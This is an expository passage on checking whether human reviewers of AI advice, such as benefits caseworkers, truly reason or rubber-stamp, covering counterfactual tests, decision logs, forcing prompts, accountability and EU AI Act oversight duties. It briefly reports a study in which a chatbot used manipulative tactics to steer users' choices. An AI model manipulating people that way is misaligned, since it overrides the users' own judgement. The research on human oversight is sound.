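The most direct method is the counterfactual test. If the caseworker cited the clause on shift changes when she denied the claim, the office gives her a disguised copy of the file in which the contract promises fixed hours instead. Everything else, including the AI's advice, stays the same. If she still denies the claim, the clause may not have been a reason she actually acted on.

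Asking a reviewer to reconsider the original file would be easier, but she would then be defending a decision she had already made. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, found that people rarely changed their first decision in a moral dilemma after considering reasons on both sides, and that they rated the reasons for their own decision more favourably. A reviewer who keeps her verdict after her reason for it fails may therefore still have relied on that reason when she first decided.

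She may also doubt the new fact, as people in the dumbfounding interviews may have doubted that the taboo acts were harmless. For example, she might suspect that the contract contained an exception to the promise of fixed hours.

A reviewer with two sufficient reasons will also keep her verdict when one disappears, so the office should prepare another copy in which both are missing. And she may change it through noise alone. Suppose that removing the clause changes the verdict of 60% of reviewers who had relied on it and 10% of those who hadn't. If the supervisor thinks it equally likely that the caseworker did or didn't rely on it, and the verdict stays the same, the chance that she relied on it is

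0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 31%.

If the verdict changes, the chance that the clause mattered is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. One unchanged verdict is weak evidence that a rationale is false. Two unchanged verdicts on separate files with similar rationales would lower the chance to about 16%, if the results are independent and the reviewer decided both files in the same way.

The test also comes too late to show for certain what produced the first verdict. A caseworker may have denied the claim on a hunch, written about the clause, and only then come to rely on it. To avoid this, the office can include the clause for some reviewers and leave it out for others before anyone decides, as it did with the label. Suppose 90 of 100 reviewers deny the claim when the clause is there, and 50 of them cite it. In another group, 80 of 100 deny the claim without the clause. If removing the clause never makes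 a denial more likely, only 10 of the first group's denials depended on it. At least 40 of the 50 who cited it would have denied the claim anyway, though some of them may have relied on the clause and also had another reason that was enough by itself.

### Clues in speed and wording

All five tests take time, so supervisors may prefer to look for signs of reasoning in the rationale itself. Its length and fluency are poor signs, because people explained swapped choices at about the same length as real ones, and the explanations sounded much the same. The reviewer's confidence is also a poor sign, since people can be confident in false reports about their own choices.

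Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Commentary: Fairness is intuitive*, point out that fast decisions need not be intuitive, even if intuitive decisions are fast. A reviewer who gives a quick verdict may be following a hunch, but people also decide quickly when a case is easy. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, examined choices that other research might have classed as intuitive or deliberate. After they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option, neither type was systematically faster.

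Timing is more useful for comparing groups than for judging individuals. Haverals and Martin's participants took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 seconds with them, which suggests that some people used the labels to avoid some of the reading. For an individual, timing can still rule some things out. A caseworker who had a forty-page contract open for 20 seconds didn't read it all, though she could have found the relevant clause with a search or read it in the AI's summary.

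More detailed records of reading are still ambiguous. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of AI responses, so that 300 annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Annotators agreed less on pairs they spent longer reading, probably because those pairs were harder to judge. An annotator who read only a few of the words may have been careless, or one response may have been plainly worse. In 74% of cases where annotators went back to reread, the last response they returned to was the one they then chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest this was a final check, but it could equally have been a search for reasons to support a choice already made.

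Overlap with the AI's text is a better sign, but it needs a baseline. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares the claims in a peer review of a scientific paper with those in AI-written reviews of the same paper. In one example, an AI-written review had a similarity score of 0.827, but human reviews of that paper still averaged 0.637 because they discussed the same work. Similarly, a caseworker and an AI that both read the contract will both mention the shift clause.

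An office can get a clearer result by having the caseworker make notes before she sees the AI's summary. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) similarly doesn't count wording as the AI's if the participant wrote it first. But copied wording only establishes where the words came from, since the caseworker may have copied a sentence because it changed her mind. A mistake that appears in both texts is stronger evidence. If the AI's summary gives the wrong resignation date and her rationale repeats it, she probably took the date from the summary without checking the letter.

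### Testing people at work

Participants in both the authorship-label study and the study of scientists gave informed consent, and a university ethics board approved each study. Caseworkers are in a weaker position because refusing a test or doing badly on it could affect their jobs. Claimants could also be harmed if an office put false labels on live cases or let a swapped verdict stand.

Some tests need little or no deception. To measure the effect of AI approval, an office can take drafts that the AI did approve and randomly show or hide the approval. Fitting a model to past verdicts involves no false statement, although reviewers should know that the office will use their records this way. For repeated or edited files, the office can announce that some of the year's files will be tests without saying which. Reviewers may then be more careful than usual, so the results could understate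 the problem. Swapping a verdict is the hardest test to justify with staff because it requires telling a reviewer something false about her own decision. An office that does it should use closed or invented files and explain the swap soon afterwards.

A single failed test is poor grounds for disciplining a reviewer, whatever the method. If an office tests 40 caseworkers separately for an effect of the label, using the usual 5% significance threshold, it should expect about two to fail even if the label sways nobody. The results are better evidence for changing a screen or form that sways many reviewers, because the office can make that change without knowing which reviewers were swayed.

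## What should a record of a reviewer's reasoning contain?

Reviewers usually record their reasoning in a comment box after clicking "approve" or "deny". By then they have seen the AI's advice and reached a verdict, so their comments may be post-hoc justifications.

Reviewers who record their reasoning immediately after a decision may still forget or invent parts of it. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students solve anagrams, choose between gambles, complete visual patterns and add three-digit numbers in their heads. The students described their thoughts either while working on a problem or immediately after answering it. On all four tasks, the later descriptions showed substantial forgetting or invention. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that this finding depends on assuming the descriptions given during the task were accurate.

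A better record therefore has to begin before the verdict.

### Thinking aloud

The most direct method is to have the reviewer think aloud as she works. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished voicing thoughts from explaining them. A caseworker voicing her thoughts might say, "Page 23, shift changes, so they can do that. Any request for another shift? No." If someone asked her to explain her thoughts, she might say that she was checking the contract because good cause depends on what the employer promised.

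Ericsson and Simon expected that saying thoughts aloud would not change a person's thinking, as long as the thoughts were already in words and in short-term memory (what the person has in mind at that moment). But explaining their thoughts leads people to ideas they might not have had otherwise, so it can change how they solve the problem.

In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked in silence. Voicing thoughts made no detectable difference to performance (the average correlation was −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. A form that makes the caseworker explain each step may therefore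 improve her work, but it would record a different process from the one she uses on other files.

Thinking aloud can also have large effects on particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, it raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the gambles and lowered it by 14 points on addition, but made no significant difference across the four tasks combined. Ericsson and Simon's theory could explain the result for addition, because people have to remember partial sums while they talk. But the gambles met the theory's conditions, so thinking aloud should not have changed accuracy on them. Each figure came from only six students per method, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check for such effects rather than rely on the theory to rule them out. An office could do this by having some caseworkers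 review the same files in silence.

Thinking aloud misses anything the reviewer doesn't say. If the claimant's letter strikes the caseworker as evasive, she may say only "No, I don't believe this" before she looks for grounds to deny the claim. Even that remark would be useful, because it would show that she was leaning towards a verdict before she looked for reasons.

Few people in a shared office could think aloud while working on every file. An office could instead ask a caseworker to do so for a few closed claims they have never seen. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot used a similar method to study chess experts, asking them to think aloud while choosing a move in positions from games they didn't know.

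### Documents, clicks and eye movements

Software can record which documents a reviewer opened, in what order and for how long, without any effort from her. An eye-tracker can also record where on the page she looked. Russo and colleagues used one to check that students added columns of numbers from right to left, and warned any who looked back at an earlier column. They could confirm the order of the students' steps this way, but not what the students were calculating.

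These traces, like timing, are most useful for ruling things out. If the caseworker never opened the payroll records, and nobody told her what was in them, they can't have been a reason for her verdict. But opening the contract doesn't show that she relied on it, and the doctors Harries studied tended to overrate information they had looked at.

### Recording a verdict before the advice appears

Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they know whom the police suspect. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An official investigation found that circular reasoning contributed to the error, according to Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025). Reasoning becomes circular when an examiner sees a feature in the suspect's print and then finds it in the blurred crime-scene print.

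In *Sequential Unmasking* (2008), Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a remedy for DNA analysis. Under their procedure, a case manager keeps information about the suspect from the analyst. The analyst first works out which genetic variants appear in each crime-scene sample, how many people contributed to it, and how likely the test is to have missed some of their variants. The analyst also writes down which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor. The analyst sees DNA profiles from known people only after completing these steps.

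That procedure allowed analysts to change their first interpretation as often as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting changes makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They proposed *linear sequential unmasking*, in which examiners also record their confidence in each first judgement and face limits on later changes. An examiner could revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but revising a confident one might require a second examiner to review the evidence blind. Other possible limits include capping the number of changes or allowing additions but no deletions.

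The claim file corresponds to the crime-scene sample, and the AI's recommendation corresponds to the suspect's profile. The caseworker would record a verdict and her confidence in it before seeing the recommendation. Researchers have since extended the method to all forensic decisions, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) includes a worksheet for laboratories. The extended method orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is, according to *Decision-making at the crime scene*. By those criteria, the caseworker should probably read the contract before the claimant's letter and see the AI's advice last.

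Recording a first judgement doesn't stop later information from overriding it. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes an experiment on deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants changed the conclusions they had drawn from the autopsy to fit what they then learned about the circumstances. That may have been sensible, because the autopsy helped relatively little in deciding how these deaths came about. A caseworker may likewise be right to switch to the AI's view, and the log lets a supervisor see the switch and ask about it. Judging first may or may not also lead to better verdicts.

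The engineer and the annotator are judging the AI's work itself, so they can't give a verdict before seeing it. But they can write down beforehand what would count for or against it, as the DNA analyst does. For example, before opening the new code, the engineer could list the situations it must handle.

### A log for the denied claim

Suppose the caseworker first leans towards granting the claim and changes her mind after seeing the AI's advice. As before, payroll records at the back of the file show that the employer withheld a month's wages. Her log might look like this.

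| Time | Entry | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Criteria | Could the employer change shifts? Did the claimant raise the problem first? Was there other good cause to quit? | Compare with the benefit rules |
| 10:03–10:11 | Evidence opened | Claimant's letter, 4 minutes; employer's statement, 3 minutes; contract, pages 1–6 of 40, 1 minute | System data |
| 10:12 | First verdict | Grant, 60% confident. "I would deny if the contract let the employer change shifts." | System data for the verdict and time; her word for the rest |
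| 10:13 | AI's advice appears | Deny. The summary cites the shift clause on page 23. | System data |
| 10:14–10:17 | Evidence opened | Contract, page 23, 2 minutes; letters to the employer, 1 minute | System data |
| 10:18 | Revised verdict | Deny, 80% confident | System data for the verdict and time; her word for the confidence |
| 10:18 | What changed it | "The clause on page 23, which I hadn't read. I also found no request for another shift." | System data show when she opened the page; her word that it changed her mind |
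| 10:19 | What would reverse it | "A signed contract with fixed hours, or a serious breach by the employer, such as unpaid wages." | Her word, unless someone tests it with an edited file |

A comment box would have contained only the explanation from 10:18, without her earlier verdict or any sign of when the AI's advice appeared.

The condition she wrote at 10:12 is the best evidence of her reasoning, because she couldn't have composed it to fit advice she hadn't seen. The AI then pointed her to a clause that met the condition, and she read the clause before changing her verdict. The clause probably changed her mind, though the AI's authority may have helped. If she had switched to "deny" within ten seconds without opening anything, it would be more likely that she had just accepted the advice.

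A hunch would be harder to recognise, since a quick, confident denial can also be the right response to a clear case.

A supervisor can also use the log to find a mistake that isn't visible in the rationale. The caseworker says that unpaid wages would reverse her verdict, but she never opened the payroll records. The supervisor can spot this by comparing the last entry with the list of documents, and then needs to check only the payroll records.

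If the list of waiting claims already marks this one as "AI: deny", the caseworker sees the advice before she gives her first verdict, and the 10:13 entry in the log is wrong. An office should also record any other guidance she receives, such as a remark from a supervisor. *Decision-making at the crime scene* similarly recommends that investigators keep systematic records of what they learn before and during an examination.

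Some of these features already exist in software. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals and academic papers. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences, and logs the reviewers' decisions and other activity. For each criterion, the AI provides a justification, excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy, so reviewers can check its claims without redoing the whole evaluation.

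DOCUEVAL records less of the reviewer's thinking than the sample log does. Reviewers can mark the AI's mistakes and explain them, but the published design doesn't include a confidence rating, the reason for a change of verdict or what would reverse it. The record could therefore show that a reviewer switched to the AI's view but not why. The tool also uses reviewers' feedback to improve later evaluations, so a false explanation could affect more than one file. Its developers demonstrated it on one simulated review of a research paper but didn't test it with reviewers, so it's unclear whether people would write careful first evaluations or enter anything to unlock the AI's evaluation.

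### How such records fail

Reviewers may write their records to satisfy auditors. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that the duty to keep records and give reasons causes delay, cost and "defensive documentation" at American agencies. For example, revising a single number in an air-pollution standard took three years and a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a concise statement. Caputo writes about whole agencies, but a caseworker could respond defensively to a log too. If auditors check which documents she opened, she can click through all of them without reading them. If changing a confident verdict triggers a second review, as Dror and colleagues suggest for forensic examiners, she can avoid that review by never reporting high confidence.

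The caseworker might also use an AI to write her rationale, either by pasting its justification into her entry or by asking a chatbot what a careful reviewer would write. DOCUEVAL has a setting in which the AI gives a score first and then writes an explanation to justify it. A reviewer who copied that explanation would be presenting the AI's post-hoc justification as her own reasoning. An office can reduce the problem by storing the AI's text in a separate field and saving a timestamped copy of each version of the reviewer's entry. It can't stop her from retyping what she has read, although a condition she recorded before the advice appeared is harder to copy from it.

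Detailed logs take time as well. If the typed entries take three minutes per claim, a caseworker who reviews 20 claims a day spends an hour on them. In Nevada, where officials expect a human review to take 10 to 30 minutes, the entries would add 10% to 30% to the time for each review. An office could collect the automatic entries for every claim and the typed ones for a random tenth, which would take about six minutes a day. But the caseworker would know which claims needed typed entries and might take more care over them. Without extra time, she may also read less of the file, which would make the review worse even though the record is longer. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) advises organisations to give people enough time for review, and warns against oversight that is only a procedural formality.

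Finally, a manager could use a record of every page a reviewer views and every pause she takes to rank caseworkers by speed, which would encourage them to accept the AI's advice. Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that monitor employees or evaluate their performance count as high-risk, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. An ordinary activity log may not be an AI system, but an AI tool that scored reviewers from their logs would probably count as high-risk. The Act has also banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, with limited exceptions, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An office that used an AI system to infer a reviewer's stress from her voice or eyes could therefore break the law.

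### What European law requires

Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but the EU's AI Act is more specific, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The Act's logging and oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, but generally not to an engineer's coding tool or an annotator's choice between chatbot answers.

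These duties do not yet apply. A 2026 EU regulation postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, so a European benefits office could use an older system for several more years before the duties applied to it.

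Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must identify the people who checked a result only if the system does remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record.

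Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2026 draft from the European standards body CEN, interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the AI system was functioning. That definition doesn't include reconstructing how the reviewer reached her verdict. A related international draft comes closer by listing interventions by users or operators among the events that trigger logging, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025). Neither standard was final in June 2026 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026).

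A log might record the time and a caseworker's user ID when she overrides the AI. If she accepts the AI's advice, the log may record only routine activity, whether or not she checked the file.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). A provider could try to meet the last requirement with training material or an on-screen warning, but a caseworker who knows about automation bias can still accept a recommendation without checking it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess such requirements.

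According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must also inform workers before using such a system in the workplace. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart is not proof of oversight. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, what she has authority to decide, when she should intervene and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even this advice doesn't include recording her reasons for accepting an ordinary recommendation.

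None of the three articles requires reviewers to record their reasons. Article 86 comes closer, since it gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But it doesn't require a record of the reviewer's thinking as she decides, so an office could wait to write the explanation until the claimant asks for it. The office could also meet its logging and oversight duties while collecting reasons only in a comment box that opens after the reviewer has entered her decision.

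## What gets reviewers to reason before they decide?

To change how a caseworker decides, an office has to change what she sees first, what she has to write, who will question her, or what happens when she misses a mistake. A log can show that she switched to the AI's view without opening the file, but it doesn't make her open it. A remedy might make verdicts more accurate, rationales truer, or both, but most experiments have measured only the verdicts.

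### Judging before the advice appears

Judgement-first review is meant to make the reviewer read the file herself and compare the AI's verdict with her own instead of starting from it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, a supposed AI system contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% gave the rating that fitted the statements, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

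But the 66.2% was measured before people received any advice. When they saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43.2% chose the right rating. Among people who saw the assessment first, 34.2% were right at the same step, and the difference could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had the same outcome. After seeing the AI's assessment, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right on all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 29.5% of the others.

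Few people simply adopted the AI's error. In the first experiment, 74 people judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment. Afterward, 32 gave the right rating and 10 gave the AI's. The other 32 must have chosen "medium", which suggests that they were compromising.

Pathologists did something similar in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which measured how far they moved from their own first assessment towards the AI's:

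weight of advice = (final − first) / (AI's − first).

The pathologists gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51. If a caseworker first estimated an overpayment at $2,000 and the AI estimated it at $5,000, a weight of 0.5 would move her to $3,500. The pathologists moved towards the AI whether its advice would improve their assessment or make it worse.

Two trials with doctors were no more encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians difficult cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Clinicians who answered before consulting the AI scored 82% on average, and those who could use it from the start scored 85%, but this difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who could use the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so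 clinicians who answered first had few AI errors to correct.

The AI may not have been independent either. Clinicians who answered before consulting the AI pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Judging by the transcripts, these answers seem to have influenced the AI's analysis, even though it was instructed to analyse the case separately. An office that wants two separate opinions should have the AI finish its analysis before showing it the reviewer's verdict.

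Judging before seeing the AI's advice brought no overall improvement in a study where the AI came to fail badly, which is when judging first ought to help most. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to zero in the last ten. In the last ten, physicians who judged first got 52.1% right after seeing the advice, and those who saw the advice first got 64.6% right. With only 24 people in each group, that gap on its own could be due to chance.

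The physicians' unaided accuracy stayed steady, but their confidence in their unaided answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable.

There is some evidence for having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. Overall, though, these trials are weak evidence that judging first improves final verdicts, and none tested whether people's reasons were true. Judging first does give an office a first verdict that the AI's advice can't have shaped.

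### Keeping the two verdicts apart

If people give up good judgements when they see bad advice, an office could avoid showing them the advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their verdict stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice decides.

A simulation of this procedure used recorded decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

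However, separate judgement was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. It was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who had disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while a second person chose the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had been right kept their answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Separate judgement was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

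With a better AI, the gain can disappear. Suppose the caseworker and a colleague are each right on 75% of claims, the AI is right on 90%, and all three make independent mistakes. The procedure is then right with probability

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.90.

That equals the AI's own accuracy, although 30% of claims would need a second person. The stronger argument for separation may be that neither person could have copied reasons from the AI. Berger and colleagues analysed only verdicts, so their study doesn't show whether people's rationales would be truer.

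### Prompts that slow the reviewer down

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick judgement to make a person think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to get people to think before accepting AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer the question themselves first.

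| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant followed the AI | 64% | 48% | – |
| Participant picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the forcing steps reduced the damage, but people without any AI still did much better. Over all the questions, people found the best replacement about equally often with a forcing step (33%) and without one (35%). The effects of the three steps did not differ significantly, so answering first was not detectably better than waiting half a minute. People who trusted the AI more and liked using it more did worse when it was wrong. An office that chose its software by staff satisfaction might therefore choose the version with which staff catch fewer errors.

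Later results are less favourable. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices, such as which hotel to book, while talking to a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. Without a warning, they followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on mental health emergencies, in which forcing steps did not counteract a biased AI.

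*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes earlier work in which people who enjoy demanding thought gained more from forcing steps than others did. These steps may therefore be least helpful to the reviewers most likely to accept advice without thinking.

Changing the advice could take less effort than adding a step. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. A benefits system could similarly display "shift clause on page 23" instead of "deny". The caseworker would still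 have to decide what the clause meant for the claim, although the AI's choice of clause could influence her.

These experiments measured choices. Nobody checked whether a pause or a prompt made people's explanations of those choices more accurate.

### Expecting questions from someone

People who know that they will have to explain themselves may think harder, or they may only prepare a better defence. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, concludes that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under particular conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They must not know what their audience thinks, or they can adopt its view. The audience should also care about accuracy and ask how they reached the decision, instead of judging them by its outcome.

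When reviewers learn that they must give reasons matters, because people who have already decided tend to defend their decision. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock varied the order in which people read the evidence in a murder case. People normally gave too much weight to what they read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgement did not, but telling people only after they had read the evidence made no difference. A comment box that opens after a caseworker clicks "deny" could likewise come too late to affect her reasoning, unless she expects it and knows that someone will question what she writes.

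In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong instructions. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance caught more of the problems the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

The effect is less reliable among professionals. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to remember warning signs that had never appeared. Accountability can improve verdicts, at least among students, but the research doesn't establish that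 it makes rationales true.

Paying people for accuracy can also give them a stake in being right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that such payment made people more likely to override AI advice but did little to restore their willingness to admit ignorance. In one experiment, about 35% of answers without AI were "I don't know" or the equivalent. With AI, the share was 1% without payment for accuracy and 7% with it.

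A benefits office could tell caseworkers each morning that a supervisor will ask about one of that day's claims, chosen at random. The supervisor should hide any preference for strict or lenient verdicts, and ask what the caseworker looked at and what would have changed her mind. The questions must also go beyond whether the paperwork is in order. Caputo argues that American administrative law has increasingly used procedure as a substitute for checking whether agencies' decisions are correct, and a supervisor could do the same with a caseworker's decisions.

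### When agreement is the cheaper choice

Some offices ask for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the AI. This makes it easier to agree with the AI, though the practice may seem sensible because overrides are unusual and managers want to understand them.

Suppose a caseworker would give up ten minutes of her time to avoid a wrong verdict, and she thinks the AI's advice is wrong with probability *q*. If she overrides it, she is right with probability *q* and wrong otherwise, so overriding is worth

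10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 10(2*q* − 1) minutes

more to her than agreeing. If an override requires a rationale that takes five minutes to write, and agreement requires none, it is worth her while only when *q* is above 0.75. She would let a denial stand even if she thought it 70% likely to be wrong. If both verdicts require a five-minute rationale, the threshold falls to 0.5.

Requiring the caseworker to give written reasons whether she agrees or disagrees with the AI would take more time. At 20 claims a day, spending five minutes on each rationale would take an hour and forty minutes a day. Agreeing would also still take less effort than disagreeing if she could copy her reasons from the AI's summary, so the office would have to hide the summary until she had written her own.

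Field evidence only partly fits this argument. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues report that the officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. If an official changes a rating, someone else must validate the change. This extra step may discourage disagreement, but officials may also agree because they trust the system or lack time.

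In one randomised trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), American judges given risk scores followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time. In 2011 Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, and required judges who departed from it to give a reason. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that releases rose only slightly and that judges drifted back to their old habits. Requiring people to explain disagreement is evidently not enough to make them agree when they have firm views and can easily give a reason.

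The best test of asking reviewers for reasons both when they accept and when they reject comes from a university course. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students wrote a short research proposal and then each received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately bad. One of the bad suggestions, for example, recommended an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to justify every decision.

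| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Good suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons made students more selective without making them reject good advice (the small rise in the second row could be chance). Among students who didn't accept everything, it also raised the median time to decide from about two minutes to five. The extra time may have helped as much as the reasons did, or the request for reasons may have hinted that something was wrong. Half the suggestions were bad, far more than a student would normally see, so the 24-point improvement may not carry over to ordinary work.

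The written reasons were often poor. Students accepted bad suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", and some rejected every bad suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it.

Those 18 made the right decision for a weak reason, but it may well have been their real reason. Tao and colleagues could judge whether a reason was sound, because they had designed the flaws, but they didn't test whether it had caused the decision. Their trial is good evidence that requiring reviewers to justify both acceptance and rejection can improve their decisions.

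### A reader who doesn't know whose verdict it is

People find it easier to criticise someone else's argument than their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier had people solve short logic problems and explain their answers. The researchers then showed participants other people's answers and arguments, and let them change their minds. For one problem, the argument presented as someone else's was the participant's own, and the screen credited the participant with a different answer.

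Some people noticed that the argument presented as a stranger's was their own. Of those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected it. They rejected it more often when their original answer had been wrong, so they were not simply rejecting anything that came from a stranger.

They may still have been loyal to the answer that the screen credited to them. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that people rely on outside signs to tell which opinions are theirs. Academics, for instance, sometimes look up their old articles to find out what they think. But loyalty to an answer is also a reason to have someone else check a reviewer's rationale, since a caseworker may defend a denial only because she sees her name beside it.

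The office could therefore give the file and the rationale to a second person without saying whether the verdict came from the caseworker or the AI. It would also not reveal whether the two agreed, because their agreement may not amount to two separate opinions. The second person should read the file first, because the rationale may leave out something important.

This would take the second person's time, so an office might do it only for a random sample or for the most serious denials. Trouche and colleagues tested people on logic problems with right answers, not on reviews of AI outputs. Their results suggest that a second reader would catch more bad arguments and so improve some verdicts. But even if an argument was sound, she could not tell from the file whether the first reviewer had used it to reach the verdict.

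### Planting mistakes

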